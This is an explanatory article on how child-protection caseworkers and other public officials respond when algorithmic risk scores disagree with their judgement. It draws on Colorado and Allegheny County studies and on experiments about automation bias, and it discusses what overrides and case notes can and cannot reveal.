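# When Algorithms Disagree with Caseworkers: Effects on Reasoning, Overrides and Case Records

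## What it means for an algorithm and a caseworker to disagree

Many public agencies use algorithms to help officials make decisions about individual people. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, job centres to profile job seekers, and child-protection agencies to judge which children face the greatest risk. These tools usually produce a risk score, a number computed from past records that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a specified later event. Some also give a recommendation, which names an action. The caseworker (such as a child-protection screener, benefits examiner or immigration officer) normally keeps the final say, a latitude scholars call discretion. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) follows the political scientist Michael Lipsky in defining discretion as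 the ability to use one's own judgement in carrying out policy when problems are complex and uncertain.

An algorithm and a caseworker disagree when the score or recommendation points to one action and the caseworker favours another. The disagreement may lead the caseworker to reconsider, or only to write a carefully worded note.

Most of the direct evidence on which of these happens comes from child protection, where US federal money is now going into more such tools. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million to state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). It expects to make ten awards (*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, 2026, notice number HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037).

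### A report closed at 19 out of 20

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet each morning to review new reports of suspected child maltreatment. A team can screen a report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. One report alleged that a boy was physically neglected and poorly supervised. The team favoured screening it out. Teams there discuss each report before looking at the algorithm's score, as county procedure requires. The score for this report was 19 on a scale of 1 to 20.

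*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange from verbatim transcripts of the county's meetings. A caseworker argued that a risk score of 19 was too high because the boy did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school, and the team closed the report.

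The team's decision was an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation or, as here, from the action its score implies. We cannot tell from the override alone how the team reached it. The caseworker may have rechecked the report for signs of hunger and found none, or may have picked out facts to suit a decision the team had already made, which is rationalisation. A team can also change its decision, with or without a second look at the evidence, so there are four possible outcomes.

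| | The team re-examines the evidence | The team does not re-examine the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its decision** | It rereads the report and the family's history and still finds no ground for an investigation. | It explains the 19 away, or passes over it, and turns to the next report. |
| **It changes its decision** | It notices something it had missed, such as an earlier report of the same kind, and sends an investigator. | It sends an investigator because the number is high and closing the report now feels risky. |

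Somebody typing the note at the end could honestly write "Score 19, reflects past history. Current concerns do not meet criteria. Screen out" in either of the upper cells. "Score 19. Screen in" would fit either of the lower cells, including a case in which the team had wanted an investigation from the start. Douglas County teams look at the score before they record their decision, so if a team changes its first decision after seeing the score, the record shows the change only if somebody writes it down.

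Sometimes the score is missing from the notes too. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in another Colorado county, where teams wrote the score into their discussion notes in at least 73 percent of the cases in which it was available. Teams probably consulted the score more often than that, since people can look at a number and forget to note it. For the remaining quarter or so of cases, a reader of the notes cannot tell whether there was a disagreement. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a similar problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Before the county introduced its own tool, it expected screeners to review a family's history but could not confirm that they had.

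Supervisors, auditors, courts and later caseworkers read case records, which are often the only surviving account of why an agency acted or did not. In Douglas County, the records also affect the algorithm's next score for a family, because its inputs include earlier reports on the family and whether staff screened them in or out.

### How the scores work

Much of the research concerns three tools. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Douglas County introduced its Decision Aide in February 2019, and an unnamed Colorado county began testing a similar tool in November 2020 in Grimon and Mills's experiment. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland worked on all three tools and wrote some of the published accounts.

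Each tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years of a report. In Allegheny and Douglas, the estimate is conditional on staff screening the report in. According to Grimon and Mills, the developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in agencies' own data. But officials and courts decide whether to remove a child, and the score does not directly estimate harm that never leads to removal.

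The Douglas County tool has the fullest public description. Its developers started with 221,519 records from the Denver area and one neighbouring county, one for each child on each report (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). (Vaithianathan and colleagues list Douglas County among the sources, but Eiermann and colleagues describe the training data as excluding it.) After the developers dropped the race variables, 460 predictors remained. Of these, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits, 155 describe its history with child protection and juvenile justice, 51 give ages and genders, and 10 mark active cases. Only 26 concern the present report, and they cover who is on it and in what role, but not what the caller said had happened.

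The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors to give the log-odds of removal:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

Here p is the probability of removal, each x is an item from the records, and each b is its weight. The developers fitted the weights with the lasso, a method that limits the sum of their absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Another method, XGBoost, predicted somewhat better on their test data, but they kept the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret. That a developer can interpret a model does not mean that caseworkers see the reasons for its scores. In the unnamed county, teams knew what went into the score and what it predicted, but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

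To convert the probability into a score, the developers ranked the Denver-area records by predicted risk and divided them into twenty equal bands. The lowest 5 percent score 1 and the highest 5 percent score 20. A 19 therefore places a child between the 90th and 95th percentiles. The actual risk is far below 95 percent, though the score is easy to misread that way. In Douglas County, at the time of the recorded meetings, a score of 20 meant about a 35 percent chance of removal, and any score below 9 meant less than 5 percent. The scale in the unnamed county rises just as unevenly, from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The screens in both Colorado counties displayed these percentages, but staff still talked about the 1-to-20 score.

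When a team weighs an allegation about one child, the score it sees may belong to another. A report often names several children, including brothers and sisters about whom nobody has alleged anything, and the tools compute a score for each. Douglas County uses the highest score for the report, Allegheny shows screeners only the highest, and the unnamed county's screen displays the highest most prominently.

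Grimon and Mills report an "area under the curve" of 0.76 for the unnamed county's model, compared with 0.72 for Allegheny's. This measure of ranking accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen child who is later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who is not; chance would give 0.5. The Douglas developers also checked their scores against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. In about 27 percent of these cases, the child had scored 19 or 20, the top two scores, on a report more than 60 days earlier. The score is clearly related to harm as well as removal, but the developers used each child's highest earlier score, which raises the figure slightly, and nearly three-quarters of the cases had never reached the top two scores.

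The counties also differ in when staff see the score. In a four-week trial, Douglas County tried showing it before and after the team made its decision. Showing the score first could save time and reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, but staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would simply screen the report in. The county chose to show the score after the decision. In the unnamed county, someone reads the caller's account aloud, then someone, usually the supervisor, looks up the score, and then the team deliberates. Allegheny's screeners run the tool after they have reviewed the allegations and the family's history.

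This ordering affects what anyone can later learn about disagreement. In Douglas County, there is already a decision that the score can differ from. In the unnamed county, the score may arrive before anyone has formed a view, and if it sways a caseworker at that point, no disagreement will be visible.

### Why a disagreement need not be a mistake

It is quite possible that 19 was a sound estimate for the boy in Douglas County and that the team was right to close the report. The score summarises history to predict removal over two years, while the team had to decide whether the allegation met the legal threshold for an investigation.

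Training in the unnamed county gave two examples of when the screening decision should differ from the score. If a report clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history, state law requires an investigation however low the score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but staff should screen out a report that does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. Trainers in Douglas County similarly told staff that they could screen out reports with high scores and screen in reports with low ones, and that the score reflected neither the current allegation nor the threshold for opening a case.

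Of 100 children who score 20 in Douglas County, about 35 will be removed from home within two years and about 65 will stay. If the agency screens in all 100, most of the investigations will involve families for whom no removal follows, though some of those families may need help, and if it screens out all 100, it will pass over the 35. A statistical model cannot determine which of those errors is worse. A score also does not specify an action. The Douglas tool had no cut-off that obliged staff to investigate, so whether a score of 12 "disagrees" with closing a report depends on where one sets the cut-off. Allegheny has an explicit cut-off for the highest scores, above which the screener sees a recommendation to screen in and needs a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

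A family may be likely to have a child removed and still gain little from another investigation, for instance because a social worker is already visiting. The model estimates only the level of risk, which Grimon and Mills distinguish from the marginal benefit of investigating.

When a caseworker and an algorithm disagree, the caseworker isn't right by default. Before the tool went live, Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old Douglas County reports from January 2016 to April 2017. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with the highest score, 20, and 27 percent of those screened out were reported again and placed within two years. Staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with the lowest score, 1, and 0.3 percent of those screened in were later placed. I think this is a strong reason to look twice at a report when a child scores 20. But the score can't show which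 individual decisions were wrong, since 73 percent of the screened-out children who scored 20 were not both reported again and placed within two years.

### Signs of reflection and signs of defence

A reflective response means re-examining the evidence because of a disagreement, whether or not the decision changes. Observers cannot see the thinking itself, but they can see what people do after the score appears. Signs of reflection include opening an old case file, rereading part of the caller's account, telephoning the person who made the report, asking a new question, and stating what fact would change the decision. In the written record, the best sign is a detail about the family that was not in the notes before then.

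People's own reports that they thought harder are weaker evidence. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a strong consensus among staff in Douglas County that the scores helped teams consider history and think more critically, but this came from simulated meetings held before the launch, with the tool's developers present.

Defensive record-keeping is writing mainly to protect the writer from later blame, without re-examining the decision. One sign is that the explanation gets longer although nobody has looked anything up. Another is a reason that would fit any family with the same score, perhaps repeated word for word in other files. A defensive note also tends to record that the team consulted the tool and informed a supervisor, but contains little about the child. Discussion in the meeting about who will read the note is a further sign. Douglas County planned for its intake manager and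 an administrator to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close, so staff there knew who might read their explanations. Researchers use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. This expectation could lead staff to re-examine the decision as easily as to write a protective note.

Rationalisation is a fault in the reasoning, while defensive record-keeping is a fault in the writing, and either can occur without the other. For example, a team may explain away a score and write nothing down. Rationalisation can be hard to identify, as the remarks about the soap and the journey home show. Eiermann and colleagues class arguments of this kind as rationalisation, but the caseworker was citing facts from the report, and these may have been good evidence. Judging the argument requires knowing whether the team had already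 weighed those facts before the score of 19 appeared or went back to the report because of it.

The tone of a case note is a poor guide to whether the caseworker reflected. A caseworker who rereads the whole file may still write a stiff, self-protective note with an auditor in mind, and a fluent, thoughtful-sounding note can come from someone who never reopened the file.

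## What caseworkers say when a score contradicts them

Caseworkers mostly voice their disagreements with scores in conversation, which agencies rarely record. Douglas County filmed meetings for Eiermann and colleagues to study during a randomised trial of its new tool. Only some screening teams in the trial could see the score. Of the 52 recordings, 41 were usable. The transcripts cover 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, about five per meeting, from soon after the tool's launch. Only some of these reports went to teams that could see the score, and the article does not give the number.

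The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, though a clear one could take a minute and a difficult one 40. On average they spent three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the caller's account and three on a first discussion, so teams with access to the score had usually spent about ten minutes on the family before they opened it. Much of the information was ambiguous. Callers left out details, parents in custody disputes made claims that were hard to check, and a long family history might or might not be relevant to the new allegation.

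### Scores that matched and scores in the middle

When the score matched the team's decision, the team acknowledged it and moved on. One team said a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense" and "is nice". A caseworker explained: "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view.

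Teams had little use for scores near the middle of the scale. One team, still undecided after discussing a complicated report, looked up the score, found an 8 and decided it roughly matched their own feeling: "It's like, eh?" A caseworker in another discussion called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third described middling scores as "useless".

A score of 8 meant a chance of removal under 5 percent. In the transcripts, caseworkers never used the percentages on the screen to set a level of risk above which they would investigate. They seem to have treated 10 as roughly the midpoint of the scale, so an 8 seemed uncertain to them even though the percentage beside it was fairly reassuring. They may not have lost much by reading mid-scale scores this way, since the percentages there differ only moderately from one score to the next.

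### Explaining the score away

Caseworkers talked most about the score when it surprised them. Some teams made a game of guessing it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and heard that the score was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had a history, learned that it was "not too bad" and said "I'm gonna stick with 8". A score can surprise caseworkers without contradicting their decision. One team found a score of 1 lower than expected, but attributed it to the family's lack of history and did not dispute it.

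Eiermann and colleagues report that when the score pointed to a different action from the one teams had chosen, teams speculated about the tool's faults instead of re-evaluating their decisions. They gave three kinds of explanation for the disagreement.

Some caseworkers thought the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team closed another report with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's earlier reports and the concerns about the parents' substance use "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them.

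Others blamed a single factor for the score. In one case, a caller alleged that a child's parents abused alcohol but also mentioned that they had "been sober for two weeks". The team doubted that the tool could register this change and thought the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol".

The remaining explanations concerned missing context. In one case, a team argued that old allegations against a biological parent had raised the score. The child did not stay overnight with that parent and was temporarily living with a new step-parent.

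### When the explanation is sound

A caseworker is right to object that the score cannot reflect an injury in today's report, although Eiermann and colleagues call this objection, like the others, rationalisation. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports the same limitation in a similar tool in a large western county.

The omission alone does not show that a score is too high, because the 35 percent chance of removal at a score of 20 is an average over families with every sort of allegation, mild and serious. To argue for a lower figure, a caseworker needs a reason to think that this allegation is less worrying than is usual among families with that score. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much lower the figure should be. A 35 percent chance is odds of about 0.54 to 1. If an allegation this mild is half as common among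 children who are later removed as among children who are not, the odds fall to about 0.27 to 1, or a chance of about 21 percent. The caseworker then has a sound reason to discount the score, but the child still has more than four times the risk of any child scoring below 9.

The three explanations do not meet that test equally well. The model gives weight to a family's history because history predicted removal in the data, which include families whose earlier reports agencies had already investigated. The age of the earlier concerns therefore does little to show that a score of 19 is wrong. Their age may still be a good reason to close the report if the new allegation falls short of what the law counts as abuse or neglect.

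The remark about alcohol was probably mistaken. Drinking mentioned only in this call could not have raised the score, though earlier reports about drinking might have. Caseworkers made a related mistake about criminal records, which they could see but the model did not use. One caseworker suggested that a score was low because the only item in the family's past was a drink-driving charge, and added that the tool could not "catch" the family's more recent troubles. The caseworker was right about the recent troubles, but the model did not use the drink-driving charge either.

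The explanation about the step-parent was the strongest of the three. The tool uses the history of every person listed on a report, but its listed inputs don't include where the child sleeps. If a parent with a long history has little contact with the child, the score may well overstate the danger.

Caseworkers sometimes had a good reason for their decision but presented it as a criticism of the tool. They justified closing four reports by noting that social workers were already in touch with the family, or that someone had already referred a parent to a substance-abuse counsellor. Eiermann and colleagues list these among the complaints about missing context. But the tool's inputs included active child-welfare cases, so at least some of this information may already have been in the score. The better argument, which holds however high the risk is, was that state rules allowed staff to deal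 with a new concern inside an assessment that was already open.

The best evidence for rationalisation is that caseworkers objected to the score's omission of the current allegation only when the score contradicted them. Low scores leave out the allegation too, so a team that took the omission seriously would also discount the low scores that supported its decisions to close reports. Nobody in the transcripts did. An innocent explanation is that a team with several reports to get through has no reason to dwell on a score that wouldn't change its decision. Even so, people who accept a score when it agrees with them and discount it when it doesn't will end up more confident than the scores justify. Researchers have also looked for this selective use of scores in experiments.

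### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, a report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information, and the team had decided to screen it out. The score was 16. A caseworker then returned to the child's lacerations. A colleague thought the cuts might have come from scratching, and the caseworker answered that "they can't rule it out". The team revised its decision.

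This is a clear example of a reflective response. The score held no information about the child's wounds, but it prompted the team to look again at a piece of evidence they already had and to take seriously how little it settled.

The other report alleged sexual abuse, and the team had first screened it out because the child already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and urged that somebody talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report about the new concerns and proposed combining the two reports in a single investigation. The caseworker could have been worried about the child, about blame or both. Whatever the reason, the colleagues already looking into the family learned of concerns they might otherwise have missed.

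Both changes were towards investigation, and the article reports no case in which a low score led a team to close a report it had meant to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues suspect that caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than an unnecessary investigation. They point out that in the county's randomised trial, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports.

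Fear of being overruled came up once, when a team that had decided to screen out a report worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision at a second review "because of the score". The researchers count only two changed decisions and describe both, so this team presumably kept its own. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, another supervisor had to review any team decision to screen out a child under six even before the tool arrived. At least one team, then, was thinking about how the score would look to someone checking its work. We can't tell whether the team then wrote a more guarded note, because the researchers studied speech. Discussion notes, such as those Grimon and Mills analysed in the other Colorado county, would be better evidence of that.

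### How firmly the numbers support this reading

The article does not report how many times a score contradicted a team, so it is unclear whether two changed decisions is few. Teams would have changed their minds in 20% of cases if there were ten contradictions, but in only 4% if there were fifty.

Eiermann and colleagues also looked for statistical support. They expected that if teams explained contradictions away, scores and decisions would show no clear association, and they tested this with a logistic regression of the decision on the score:

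log(odds of screening in) = a + b × score

They estimated b at −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, far from statistically significant, and took this to confirm that scores rarely led teams to reconsider. The estimate is too imprecise to confirm much. A rough 95 percent interval for b is −0.10 to 0.06 per point, or about −1.9 to 1.1 in log-odds over the 19 points between the lowest score and the highest. The odds of screening in a report that scores 20 could therefore be anywhere from 0.15 to 3 times the odds for a report that scores 1. If teams screened in half of the reports scoring 1, these results would be compatible with their screening in 13 to 75 percent of the reports scoring 20.

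It is also unclear which reports went into the regression. The article gives no sample size for it and does not say whether it includes reports whose teams never saw a score, and in those cases the score could not have influenced anyone. The standard error offers a clue. In a simple logistic regression it is roughly

1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × s²)

where n is the number of reports, p is the share that teams screened in and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Douglas County had historically screened in 60 to 70 percent of reports, and scores spread evenly from 1 to 20 would have a standard deviation of about 5.8. With those values, all 207 reports together would give a standard error of about 0.025. A standard error of 0.04 implies around 80 reports. The regression may well have covered only the reports for which teams could see the score, which would be the right choice. But this is a guess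 from rounded figures, and it would be wrong if the scores were bunched together or if the researchers adjusted for several reports having come from the same meeting.

Even a precise estimate would not show whether the score changed anything. Caseworkers and the tool both draw on a family's history, so decisions and scores could be correlated even if nobody had looked at a score. Testing for an effect would require comparing each team's first decision with its final one, or comparing teams with and without access to the score.

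The regression helps the researchers' case in one way. If the true association is close to zero, teams were closing high-scoring reports about as often as low-scoring ones, so contradictions must have been common and two changes of mind would be a small fraction of them. Outsiders cannot easily check this. The analysis code is public, but the county's agreement forbids sharing the transcripts and requires the researchers to destroy them when the agreement ends.

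### Filmed meetings in one county, early on

The caseworkers knew that they were on camera ("Yes, this is why they're watching us", one told another). Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this changed much, since the caseworkers did not know what the researchers would be looking for and chatted freely about their personal lives. But small talk is weak evidence, because someone can chat about their weekend on film and still avoid saying that they are closing a report to save work, or investigating one to protect themselves. Filming might also have encouraged teams to follow procedure and open the score when they would otherwise have skipped it. Recordings also miss caseworkers who doubt a decision but let it stand without saying so.

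Teams in Douglas County had fewer chances to disagree with a high score than teams in a poorer county would have. When Vaithianathan and colleagues were writing, the county had the seventh-highest median household income in the United States and the lowest poverty rate in Colorado, 3.7 percent. The developers set the scoring bands using data from the whole Denver area, where families are typically at higher risk, so low scores are more common in Douglas County than in the area as a whole. Scores have changed decisions elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that giving supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Those supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, not whether to investigate.

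The recordings also date from the tool's first months, when many caseworkers barely understood it. All had taken a three-hour training course, but some admitted that they had not read the materials, and one compared them to graduate school papers that people read only in part. Familiarity might make such teams more responsive to the score or less. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county where teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They found that access modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, and that the effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded. Their comparison is somewhat shaky because they could not tell which meetings had been held in the morning before the tool arrived. If they are right, the Douglas County recordings were made when the score had the most influence.

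*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared screeners in Allegheny County and found that less experienced staff made decisions closer to the scores than senior staff who had made screening decisions before the tool existed. As new staff replace those who leave, an agency's decisions could move closer to its algorithm's scores even if nobody changes their mind.

### What screeners in Allegheny County knew

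For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent roughly 37 hours in Allegheny County's screening office, where staff had been using the county's tool for about five years. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked staff to think aloud while making decisions. They saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions, so most of what they learned about disagreement comes from interviews.

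In Allegheny, a single screener takes the call and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. The county's cut-off for a "mandatory" screen-in was a score of 18.

Like the teams in Colorado, staff said they overrode scores mainly because of details in the allegation and the family's circumstances. They often had specific information that the model lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come from a father's records, but staff overrode it because the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff screened the report in because the caller had described worrying things about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit. These are stronger reasons to disagree than a general complaint that an algorithm lacks the full context, because each rests on a specific fact that should raise or lower the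 estimate.

Screeners were particularly suspicious of scores for families with many past reports. They said some of these were "retaliation reports", in which separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute. The first version of the county's tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again. Later versions dropped the second outcome because high scores for it could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). But the tool still used past reports as inputs, so a dispute between parents could raise a child's score.

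One screener also objected to the tool predicting a child's risk of removal, arguing that involving the agency was bound to increase that risk "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Others accepted that a two-year forecast might complement their own focus on whether a child is safe now, but did not know how they were supposed to combine the two.

The caseworkers were right about some parts of the model and wrong about others. The county told them little about how it worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs, so they taught themselves. They would "gamble on what this score's gonna be", compare notes across the office, and sometimes run the tool with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed. They correctly worked out that past reports and very young children raised the score. But they also thought that larger families scored higher,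 when the number of children had a negative weight, and some still blamed high scores on public assistance records, which the county had removed from the model in 2018.

During one observation, a screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse by a caregiver to an old case, reran it, and watched the score go up. Allegheny's tool had included broad categories of allegation since 2018, so the objection that the score ignored the current allegation, which was accurate in Douglas County, was only partly accurate in Allegheny. Another time, a supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs. After experiences like this, some staff decided that the tool was unreliable, which gave them a reason to dismiss its next surprising score too.

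Some staff used the score for more than confirming a decision. One screener found it could help check personal bias in reports of a dirty house, where it is hard to tell whether one is judging the danger to the child or the family's way of life. Supervisors and several screeners also consulted it when they were undecided. Scores in the middle range frustrated staff as much as they did the teams in Douglas County, and staff generally disregarded those scores.

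### Pressure not to disagree too often

Several of the screeners and supervisors interviewed in Allegheny believed that the agency disapproved of disagreeing with the tool too often. This belief is nearly absent from the Douglas County transcripts. An internal analytics team in Allegheny held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but in some months staff felt they had crossed an unspoken one. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgement. One explained, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

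The caseworkers who carried out the investigations applied pressure in the other direction. They complained when they received reports that looked trivial, and because they could not see the score, it was hard to explain to them why they had been sent the report. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. A screener estimated that if the office simply followed the tool, the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

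To override a mandatory screen-in, staff had to type an explanation. The designers meant this step to make staff slow down and reflect, and staff could also use it to report scores that seemed wrong. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score was right. "It's, like, we are told why we're wrong," one said. Some had stopped giving feedback, and staff said they discussed the tool's behaviour critically with colleagues less than they used to. They also believed they now disagreed with the tool less often. If so, the decline in disagreements is weak evidence that the tool had become more convincing.

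*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023), a paper presented at the Society for Social Work and Research, found the same ambivalence in two county agencies. The researchers interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders, watched staff use the tools on seven occasions and discussed their findings with 39 people in focus groups. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as a source of information and "accountability". Practitioners complained that its predictions did not fit the content of reports or the requirements of the law, and that they did not fully understand it. The published abstract does not explain what staff meant by accountability. They may have meant that the tool prompted them to consider a family's history properly, or that it helped supervisors check up on caseworkers. The abstract also gives no examples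 of changed decisions.

People's accounts of how they respond to a score can be unreliable. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," said a caseworker in Douglas County, and several screeners in Allegheny said much the same. One told Kawakami and colleagues that they had never changed a recommendation because of the score. But the researchers watched the same screener switch a recommendation from screening out to screening in after seeing a score that was high but below the mandatory level. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, citing the high score without mentioning anything new about the child.

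## Whether contradiction changes officials' minds in experiments

People can misjudge how much a score influences them, like the Allegheny screener who claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of one. Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling what advice people see and recording what they then decide.

### Measuring how far people move

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice with a ratio called weight on advice. They ask for a first judgement, show the participant some advice, ask for a final judgement and calculate

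weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a caseworker rates a family's risk at 6 out of 20, sees the algorithm's score of 16 and settles on 8. The weight is (8 − 6) ÷ (16 − 6) = 0.2, so the caseworker moved a fifth of the way towards the algorithm's score. Someone who stays at 6 gets 0, someone who adopts the 16 gets 1, and someone who reacts against the score by dropping to 5 gets −0.1. The ratio works poorly when the first rating and the algorithm's score are close. If the score had been 7, the same move from 6 to 8 would give a weight of 2.

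People generally discount advice relative to their own judgement, as Sele and Chugunova (2024) note in *Putting a human in the loop*. A weight of 0.2 would fit that pattern, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If the caseworker and the algorithm both make unbiased estimates and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

variance of the caseworker's errors ÷ (variance of the caseworker's errors + variance of the algorithm's errors)

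Two equally accurate estimates should get a weight of 0.5 each. The algorithm's estimate should get a weight of 0.2 if its errors are typically twice as large as the caseworker's, because their variance is then four times as large. In practice the two sets of errors are correlated, because caseworkers and tools both draw on a family's history. The right weight also varies from family to family, since a caseworker sometimes knows a decisive fact, for example that the father whose record raised the score is in jail.

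Weight on advice is a poor measure of reflection because it measures how far people move toward the advice, not whether they looked at the evidence again. If caseworkers score a case 6 and the algorithm then scores it 16, one who stays at 6 has a weight of 0, whether they reopened the old file and found that the earlier reports came from a feuding relative or only glanced at the algorithm's score. One who moves to 16 has a weight of 1, whether they went back to the report and found an injury that everyone had overlooked or just wanted to avoid an argument with a supervisor.

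Averages also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.2 could result from everyone moving a fifth of the way toward the score, or from one person in five adopting it and the rest ignoring it. Yes-or-no screening decisions can hide changes in judgment too. If a caseworker investigates families rated 10 or above, moving a rating from 6 to 8 doesn't change the decision, and an observer who sees only decisions will conclude that the score had no effect.

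Most of the experimenters discussed below did not ask for a first judgement. They compared the answers of people who saw different advice, which is closer to offices where staff see the score before making up their minds. (The timing may itself matter, and Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied it in simulated criminal cases.)

### Three rival predictions

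Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker with this bias would move from 6 to near 16 even if the report contained good reasons not to.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when the evidence shows the algorithm is more accurate. A caseworker with this aversion would stay near 6 but move further if an equally accurate colleague had said 16. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats the two tendencies as opposites, since one leads people to comply with algorithms too much and the other too little.

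Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes about the person concerned. The same caseworker might dismiss a score of 16 for a family that seems respectable and accept it for a family they already distrust. If officials do this, asking whether they trust algorithms in general is misleading, because an average would hide how their trust varies with the person being assessed.

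Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2022). In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, this comparison would not have detected excessive deference to both the algorithm and the expert.

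The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert again made no significant difference. Selective adherence, if real, is therefore a problem with advice in general, and replacing an expert with an algorithm would not create or remove it.

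The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because civil servants may differ from the earlier participants for other reasons, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. These experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that officials give special deference to machines, but they are inconclusive on whether stereotypes affect which advice officials follow.

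### Police officers and unwelcome advice

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied advice that conflicts with professional intuition, rather than with other evidence as in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments. They gave Dutch police officers an online survey with three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations near the offenders' predicted escape routes. The system resembled one the Dutch police were developing.

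In earlier interviews, officers had told the researchers that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by highway in fast cars. Advice to go to the location near the highway therefore matched officers' usual judgement, and advice to go to the other location contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice matched their judgement and whether it came with a short explanation. They sent the survey to about 400 officers, 124 of whom completed at least one scenario, for a total of 294 completed scenarios.

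Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in matching advice averaged 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. Trust in contradicting advice averaged 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The estimated gap between the two kinds of advice was 0.38 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.62.

In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted recommendations that contradicted their own judgment somewhat less than those that confirmed it, but their average trust in contradicting recommendations was still well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

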